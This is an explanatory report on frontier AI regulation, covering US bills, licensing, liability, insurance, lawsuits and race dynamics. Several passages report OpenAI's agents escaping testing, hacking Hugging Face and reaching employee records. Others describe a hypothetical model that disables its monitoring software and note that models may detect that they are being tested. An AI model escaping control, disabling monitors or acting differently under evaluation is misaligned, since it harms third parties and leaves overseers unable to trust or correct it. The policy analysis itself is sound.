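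The Trump administration at first worried that overregulation would chill AI development, and it fought the states' attempts to regulate frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In a December 2025 executive order, it objected that fifty sets of state rules would be especially hard on start-ups. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted a remarkable shift in what senior officials said and did. The White House started to intervene, but through voluntary agreements and existing export controls. It also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. That force set the December 31 deadline for developers to hire auditors.

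In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compares AI regulation to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists demanded and bootleggers got rich from. In his comparison, the worried researchers are the Baptists, and the biggest AI companies are the bootleggers, who would like rules that keep start-ups out. He also argues that most of the harmful things people might do with AI are already crimes. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

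Smaller developers fear that the largest companies will shape the rules to fit their own existing practices. If audits and compliance staff cost $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. The state laws' $500 million revenue threshold partly addresses this problem, and a federal law could include one too.

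Without a new regulator, prosecutors and courts usually act only after harm has happened, often years later. They can jail or bankrupt people who defy them. This works tolerably well for fraud, but badly when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers without instructions. The main federal hacking law punishes people who *intentionally* get into a computer without permission, and in the Hugging Face break-in it is hard to say who that person would be.

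### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation funded by American brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to join, so an expelled firm has to stop that trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

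In an AI version, the body's own examiners would bring a case against a developer that broke one of its standards. If Congress had made membership compulsory, a developer that refused to comply could lose the right to operate. The attraction is expertise, since a private body can pay closer to industry salaries and its staff could write technical standards that Congress would get wrong.

FINRA's record is mixed, though. A review it commissioned found that it had received several credible tips about the financier Allen Stanford years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed in 2009, and had not followed them up properly. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single one can dominate it, whereas a body with five or six important members, each paying a large part of its budget, would find it much harder to punish one.

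Speed is another problem for a private AI regulator. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much power alone. To halt a model immediately, an AI regulator of this kind would probably need a government official to approve the order.

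### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would give the government a way to stop a model, with a judge making the decision. Politico published the confidential text in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the trigger as a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators, whom the developers may pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

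The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model for the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI safety, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. A judge would surely consider that anyway, since the government's case would be about more than 50 people dying. But a judge deciding a technical question from scratch may take weeks, and the model could be in use throughout.

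Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Hashim's readers that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also preempt, or override, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Stronger rules would then require a new act of Congress.

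Anthropic calls these sensible policies it has promoted since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim also credits the draft with good rules on company security and with addressing containment failures and automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act, then before Congress, handled less well.

Anthropic presumably wants a judge involved because the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June, which is a reasonable concern. But a court could review an official's order soon after the official stops the model. This would protect the company from abuse without leaving a dangerous model running in the meantime.

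### Three bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer draft that she wrote with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that its preemption would make things worse overall. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23 with three sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

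The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license outside verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules, including on what a safety framework must contain. The definition of an incident in this summary includes loss of control of a model and, unlike California's, does not require that someone be hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted.

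Trahan revised the bill in November without Obernolte's formal support. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the bill now sets a minimum that states can exceed and treats self-improving AI as a new kind of catastrophic risk.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A day earlier, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is its only Republican backer. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials write the safety standards that models must meet. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills and judges SAFE the strongest.

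| | Approval before release | Evaluators inside companies | State law | Power over internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | No; a court can block a model | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Overrides the states' frontier laws | A court can block use as well as release |
| FRONTIER Act | No; officials can block a model | Independent verifiers, not government staff | States can go further | The July version let officials suspend development |
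| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent verifiers, not government staff | States can go further | The approval requirement applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Must meet government standards; officials can block it | Yes, government staff | States can go further | Government tests come before internal use |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a bill that would have combined a legal duty of care for AI companies with an override of state laws. States now have more to protect from a federal override, since California published proposals in November for mandatory standards, independent monitors inside laboratories and emergency shutdowns.

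In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen demanded, at a minimum, safety standards that the government writes and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE appears to meet all three demands. FRONTIER falls short because it has no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could have its framework checked by a licensed verifier and still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

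### One model under three bills

Suppose a developer has trained a model that it plans to release in six months but wants its own researchers to start using on Monday. In a test on Friday, the model switches off its monitoring software in 3 out of 100 trials. The company promised in its framework that this would never happen. The managers think they can repair the monitor over the weekend and go ahead.

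Under FRONTIER, no federal standard makes 3 in 100 a failure, so the company has broken only its own rule. It might not have to tell anyone straight away, because the July definition of an incident leaves out deception during a planned evaluation. If the revised bill keeps that wording, officials may first learn about the test from a verifier weeks later. They could then step in, but the researchers would have been using the model since Monday.

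MONITOR would be much stricter about the release. In six months the company would have to apply for approval, without which it couldn't sell the model, and a verifier's report on the failed test could get the application rejected. Until then, the approval rule wouldn't stop the company from using the model internally, which is where OpenAI's agents were running when they got out. Officials could still block a dangerous model if they knew about it.

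Under SAFE, a proposed AI safety law, government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally. If the model failed their standard, the Commerce Secretary could stop the developer from deploying it. Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

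All this assumes that SAFE has taken full effect, which would happen 18 months after it passed. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, most of it would start on January 1, 2029. A developer that released a major model every 110 days would release about five in those 18 months. The world's capacity to run agents would grow nearly tenfold over the same period if it kept growing 4.6-fold a year.

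The Secretary's emergency power would start almost at once, but it is for models that pose what Jacobs calls a "serious and immediate danger". Officials could argue either way about whether 3 trials in 100 would qualify, and the company's lawyers would argue that they don't. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* sensibly argues that somebody has to settle what evidence triggers a shutdown, and rehearse the shutdown, before an emergency.

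### Banning superintelligence

SAFE would also give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests models. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much the developer puts into building them. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and his co-authors think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

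Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress make that kind of decision itself. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI far more capable than people and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. It would also pause advanced AI development and ban any system with certain "precursor" traits, whether or not anyone had shown that system to be dangerous.

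Supporters of a ban argue that a regulator can't license a model that nobody knows how to test. Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the model can detect that it is being tested, and the first real failure could be irreversible. They also argue that a ban spares officials from having to refuse a company that has already spent billions of dollars on a model.

It is hard to define which AI the ban should cover. A definition limited to AI that clearly surpasses people would apply too late, which is presumably why the bill lists precursors. But the earlier the precursors apply, the more useful software they cover. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026), objects that they already cover current systems. Making the ban permanent is also a strong commitment. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement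 on superintelligence would have let a ban end once scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe and the public wanted it.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. CAISI could order something close to this under SAFE, but a regulator could relax its own rule if the evidence improved or a president told it to.

### Is licensing a good idea?

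Licensing had more mainstream support in 2023 than it has had since. OpenAI publicly supported it for powerful models that year, and a Senate proposal published on Sen. Blumenthal's website would have had an independent body register developers, audit them and make licences conditional on testing.

The best argument for licensing is that it works before anyone gets hurt. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The law let the drug go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data. Meanwhile, doctors in Europe discovered that the drug was causing severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in America. Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects, only that the company hadn't shown the drug was safe. A rule that put the burden of proof on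 the company would have made her job easier.

Licensing would also require every American developer to pass the same test, so a company would lose less by being careful. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause because its competitors wouldn't pause with it.

However, a licence can protect the companies that already have one. Large developers can afford the lawyers, know the officials and will supply many of the experts who write the tests. Regulators can also come to rely on the companies they oversee. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. MONITOR's use of outside verifiers creates a milder version of this risk, particularly if developers can choose the verifier.

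A regulator that approves model releases would also make mistakes. Suppose developers apply to release 40 models a year, two of which are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. In an average year it stops 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones, so about two in three refusals are errors. It also misses one dangerous model every five years on average.

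If each error delays a safe model for four weeks and costs its developer $380 million a week, the errors cost about $5.8 billion a year. Licensing is still worthwhile if the dangerous models it stops would have done more than $3.2 billion of damage each, on average. A model that could help someone start a pandemic easily meets that threshold, but one that sometimes writes bad code does not. These figures are invented, and lost sales overstate the cost to society because customers can use another model in the meantime, but the comparison suggests requiring licences only for the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

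A slow regulator could do as much harm as an inaccurate one. A licensing law has to specify what happens if officials miss the deadline for reviewing a model. If the agency is understaffed, automatic approval, the rule for drugs in 1960, will let models through without a finished review, while automatic refusal will amount to a ban.

The United States already has a rough form of licensing through export controls, and Hashim and his co-authors say MONITOR would in effect make it official. An ordinary statute would probably add public rules and normal court review. Even companies that dislike licensing might prefer such a statute to the current system.

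### What the companies ask for

The leading developers agree with the bills on outside evaluation, at least in principle. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". The disagreements are over who makes the final decision.

Anthropic would give oversight to a judge, while Google prefers a federally supervised industry body. Licensing is no longer OpenAI's main proposal. Its federal blueprint relies on audits by private assessors and a check that a model must pass before government agencies can buy it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the strength of such a check depends on whether CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five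 frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Under a purchasing rule, a developer that fails can still keep the model for its own use or sell it to anyone except the government. MONITOR would stop the sale, and SAFE could stop both the sale and the developer's own use.

The companies and the bills in Congress differ most clearly on whether federal law should override state law. Anthropic's draft would override the states' frontier laws, and the institute criticises OpenAI's blueprint for overriding state rules before federal standards exist. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. OpenAI's position is a little awkward because in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

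On the pace of development, employees of AI companies have asked for more than their employers have proposed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides responds by having CAISI track how far AI can improve itself, which would produce useful measurements but wouldn't slow development.

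### The Manchester Compact

Under an American law, companies could still use their usual excuse that someone abroad will build the dangerous model anyway. Britain wants an international response through the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the European Union. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

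The proposed compact doesn't yet have a trigger, a regulator or a penalty. G20 declarations need every member's agreement and aren't legally binding, so the compact may just be a longer version of the Seoul commitments. Shared incident reports would still be useful, because if AI agents in one country attack a company in another, the victim's government currently depends on the developer or its home government to explain what happened.

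A stronger agreement would let countries check on one another. The developers that say they would support a joint pause want such checks first, and no company can provide them alone. Inspectors would need to find the big data centres and tell whether each one is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Finding them is fairly easy, because a site that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. Identifying what they are doing needs technical tools of the kind that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for.

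An international AI agreement would also have to put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join. Restricting trade in advanced chips could work similarly for AI because only a few companies make them, though China is working hard to make its own.

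*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked for the bill in September. Britain may therefore spend 2027 asking other countries to accept independent checks that it doesn't yet require of developers at home.

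## Can liability and insurance make safety pay?

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, gives a company a reason to prevent its models from hurting people and lets it choose the cheapest way to do so. It can work without officials judging whether a model is dangerous, which every bill now before Congress would require them to do.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, but badly when a company can't pay for the worst harm it might cause or has a good chance of escaping a lawsuit. Frontier developers know far more about their models than any regulator, but the worst accidents could cost more than the developers own.

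### What a victim has to prove

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays for harm from certain dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, however careful it was. Under product liability, it pays for harm from a defective product, such as one with an unsafe design or inadequate warnings.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and wrecks a hospital's computers, which nobody told it to do.

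| Rule | What the hospital must prove | Its biggest difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and this caused its losses | Showing what a careful developer would have done, when the industry has few settled standards |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the losses | Persuading a judge to treat testing AI agents like blasting |
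| Product liability | The model was a defective product, and the defect caused the losses | An internal test model may not count as a product, because nobody sold it |

American courts also often refuse to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, which is what most hacking causes.

Under a California law in force since January, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). But the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that the hospital's own security was partly to blame.

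### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance this year of causing a disaster that does $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $0.5 billion would cut the chance to 1%. Society's expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs. Some American judges use this comparison to decide whether a company was careless, and they would say the developer should have paid for the precaution.

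But if the developer has $20 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that. The precaution cuts its own expected loss from $0.4 billion to $0.2 billion, so it would be spending $0.5 billion to save $0.2 billion. Its shareholders do better if it skips the precaution. Switching from negligence to strict liability doesn't help, because the company runs out of money at the same point.

| Most the developer can lose | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving | Worth $0.5 billion? |
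|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Breaks even |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

The law could make the developer buy insurance. If victims could claim only on the policy, the policy would have to cover more than $50 billion to change the developer's choice. If they could also take the developer's own $20 billion, a policy of just over $30 billion would be enough. Either way, insurance works only if the insurer notices the precaution and charges less for it. If the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same, insurance makes the problem worse, because the insurer now pays for the accident instead of the developer.

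### Would anyone sell the insurance?

Insurers can be good safety inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring American boilers in 1866, when explosions were common, and sent engineers to inspect the boilers it covered. It had thousands of boilers to learn from, whereas an insurer of frontier AI developers would have about five large customers and no past disasters from which to calculate a price. If each customer paid $1 billion a year for $50 billion of cover, a single claim for the full amount would use up ten years of premiums from the whole industry. That claim would also be more than three times what the world paid for cyber insurance in 2024.

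One way round this may be to copy the nuclear industry. American operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each plant, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $16 billion in total. Five AI developers could similarly agree that each would pay up to $10 billion after a disaster at any of them, which would provide $50 billion without an insurer. But the developer at fault would pay only a fifth of the bill, so the pool would prevent accidents only if its members could inspect one another and require changes.

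### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

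Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over one they left out, so listing a risk doesn't mean the company expects it to happen. But Mowshowitz thinks this prospectus plays down the danger.

Anthropic's more ordinary legal risks are easier to price. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) lists an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses, and the rising cost of insuring directors and officers against lawsuits. Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount. That settlement is 1,500 times the largest fine California can impose for one violation of SB 53.

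Anthropic is much richer than the $20 billion company in the example. It had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Based on the share numbers Anthropic (2026) published, about $79 billion of that went to the company before fees and the rest to existing shareholders. With roughly $210 billion, Anthropic could pay for a $100 billion disaster, so the precaution would be worth buying.

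A pandemic, however, could cost far more than Anthropic could pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, about 76 times what Anthropic has. Victims would also have to compete with other creditors, including suppliers of computing power, from whom Mowshowitz estimates the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion worth. The founders and other shareholders would also lose the value of their shares, which gives them more reason to be careful than the cash alone suggests, but far less than having to pay the full $16 trillion would.

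### The suits over Hugging Face

At least three lawsuits have followed the Hugging Face break-in, and all are at an early stage. On September 29 a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The non-profit argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026) and wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

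The suit relies on the California law that stops a company from blaming its AI. That may not be enough, because the computer crime law applies to someone who *knowingly* gets into a computer without permission, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack until days after it ended. The non-profit could answer that OpenAI knew its agents were getting onto the internet, since staff had seen them do it in May. OpenAI can also question what the non-profit itself lost, because the agents broke into someone else's servers.

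The state has a stronger position. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to something the whole public relies on, and for misleading people about how safely it tested its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

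California is seeking a court order, any profits OpenAI made from breaking the law, and fines under the unfair competition law, rather than SB 53's penalties. At $2,500 each, 80 violations would cost OpenAI only $200,000, so the size of the fine depends on whether the court also counts each customer OpenAI misled as a violation. SB 53 could still come into the case because the state says OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those include its published safety framework, OpenAI would also have violated SB 53, and a violation of another law can count as unfair competition.

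OpenAI objects that California has singled it out for a problem that faces "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is a poor defence even if it's true, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a court held the owners of two tugboats liable after the barges they were towing sank in a storm. Radios would have warned the tugs of the storm, and the court rejected the owners' argument that hardly any tugs carried them.

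In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed a few days before the state's suit, four non-profits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies of building systems the companies can't control. Much of the evidence in its opening pages comes from the companies' own executives and from Anthropic's prospectus. The non-profits want a court order rather than damages, which avoids the problem of companies that can't pay. But they are asking one judge in San Francisco to decide how a whole industry should work, and the judge may well prefer to leave that to legislators.

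Even a suit that fails can uncover information. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, the company sent mostly public material and redacted documents, according to the complaint. The state can now ask a judge to order the company to hand over more.

### Tumbler Ridge and other chatbot cases

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June over violent messages. The company considered telling the police but decided the messages didn't show a credible, imminent plan.

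Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in California over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, and staff and students filed 30 more suits in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). The survivors say OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). On September 18 OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia then brought its own suit, which is also about the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

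These cases depend on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. Since 1976 California has required therapists to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, but a court would have to stretch that rule to cover a chatbot company. The families would also have to show that the police would have acted on a warning and prevented the shooting. If they win, companies will probably report many more users to the police, and most of those users would never have hurt anyone.

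Other suits concern what the chatbot told people. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son to suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Within a month, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's response to the suit and to other reports of harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta was also reviewing OpenAI's restructuring at the time, so the lawsuit wasn't the only pressure on the company, but it drew a response long before any verdict.

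A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could bring product liability claims against the maker of the companion app Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement resolved the case sooner for the family, but it also meant that no higher court would use the case to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

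### Making developers pay more

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that means liability without proof of carelessness, the hospital's case becomes much simpler. The draft would do little for the Tumbler Ridge families, because ChatGPT didn't carry out the attack. It also wouldn't increase the amount a $20 billion company could pay in damages.

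The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses that last problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants strict liability for the most dangerous AI work, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would also award them when a small accident reveals that a company was risking an accident too large for it to pay for.

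Suppose a careless way of testing agents has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million break-in, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion, but no company could pay for it. So if the break-in happens, the court charges for the risk of catastrophe by adding $10 billion to the damages. A 10% chance of paying $10 billion also has an expected cost of $1 billion, and a $20 billion company can afford the payment.

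This is ingenious, but the 1 in 10,000 figure has to come from someone's estimate. The extra damages would fall to $100 million if the jury believed an expert who said one in a million, and rise to $100 billion if it believed one who said one in a thousand. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 100 times the loss. The method also works only after a small accident has happened.

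A more modest reform would copy copyright law, which sets a range of damages for each copied work, so authors don't have to prove how much they lost. Anthropic's settlement with authors came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Congress could likewise set damages for each computer that an AI agent breaks into.

### Late verdicts and missing evidence

Courts are often too slow, as critics say. California counties and cities sued paint companies over lead paint in a case that began in 2000 and settled in 2019. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release more than 60 in that time. But the authors' suit against Anthropic took only about a year to reach a settlement, and judges can issue temporary orders within weeks. Fixed damages and clear rules make cases much faster. Even so, an executive who cuts corners today may have left the company and sold their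 shares before anyone has to pay.

Proving the cause can be even harder. If a terrorist makes a virus with help from a chatbot, several textbooks and a year of laboratory training, the victims have to show that the attack would not have happened without the chatbot. The best evidence, the chat logs, belongs to the company. If the terrorist ran a freely downloadable model at home, there may be no logs.

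The European Union has a partial remedy in its revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If the technical evidence is too difficult for a victim to obtain or explain, a court can presume that the product was defective, and the company then has to show that it wasn't. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't use it.

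Some victims never find out that they have a case. If a biased hiring tool rejects a hundred thousand applicants, they could sue together, but each receives only a rejection email that doesn't reveal the bias.

Damages can't bring back the dead, but the threat of having to pay them can still prevent deaths, as long as the company would survive to pay. That threat disappears for the worst outcomes. If an AI killed everyone or took permanent control, there would be no court to sue in, so the developer's expected legal bill for that outcome is zero, however likely it is. Its staff would still have other reasons to prevent such a disaster.

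## What stands in the way of change soon?

The heads of several frontier developers say AI is moving too fast but keep releasing new models. Some may be insincere, but a simple example shows how sincere people could do the same.

Two companies are each preparing a new model. Each can rush or take extra months to be careful. The table shows one company's payoffs, and higher numbers are better.

| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
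|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| The company rushes | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by rushing whether its rival is careful (4 instead of 3) or also rushes (2 instead of 1). The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison.

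A penalty for rushing can solve the problem only if its size times the chance of detection exceeds the gain from rushing, which is 1. A penalty of 2 therefore works only if the regulator catches rushing more than half the time. If it catches one case in four, the penalty has to be above 4.

This makes inspectors as important as fines. Suppose the penalty is 2 and the regulator can examine 60% of what developers do. The expected penalty for rushing is then 1.2, so both companies are careful. Over the next year the developers' activity grows 4.6-fold, the rate Li estimated for the world's capacity to run agents, and the regulator hires no more inspectors. It can now examine only 13% of the activity, so the expected penalty falls to 0.26 and both companies rush again, even though the law hasn't changed. To stop them, legislators would have to raise the penalty to nearly 8, or the regulator would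 need nearly four times as many inspectors.

Inspectors can't help if the fine is smaller than what a company gains by rushing. For a large developer, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million usually would be smaller.

The example leaves out reputation. Suppose a company that rushes while its rival is careful loses customers, and this costs the company 1.5. Rushing alone now earns 2.5 instead of 4, so each company will be careful if it expects the other to be. But if both rush, customers have no careful company to move to, and neither company gains by slowing down alone. The companies could both end up careful or both end up rushing, depending on what each believes the other is doing.

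Companies also face this choice repeatedly. A company that rushes today gains 1, but loses 1 in every later round if its rival responds by rushing from then on. That threat is enough to keep both careful if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. The threat no longer works if the companies think the first to automate AI research will win for good, because then there may be no later round.

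Fear of accidents has a mixed effect. A company will rush less if an accident would mostly hurt the company itself. But a catastrophe caused by a reckless rival would hurt a careful company too, so its own caution only partly protects it.

### Investors

The payoffs for rushing are large. Anthropic's record $81.3 billion share sale in November came five months after SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion, according to CBS News. Anthropic offered its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day just above $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). By the next evening they were at $88.91, a fifth below the first day's opening price.

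Those investors can't vote out Anthropic's board, but the company may need more money from them. By Mowshowitz's figures, its cash would cover only about a quarter of the computing power it has promised to buy. It has to earn or raise the other $590 billion, and both become harder if it stops releasing models. A six-month pause would be expensive for any software company, but much more so for Anthropic because it would have to keep paying for data centres.

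The rest of the country also has a financial stake in AI. About 40% of the stock market depends on investors' expectations for AI, and those shares make up a record third of American wealth, according to Axios. A politician who slows AI down may therefore reduce voters' pensions before preventing any visible harm.

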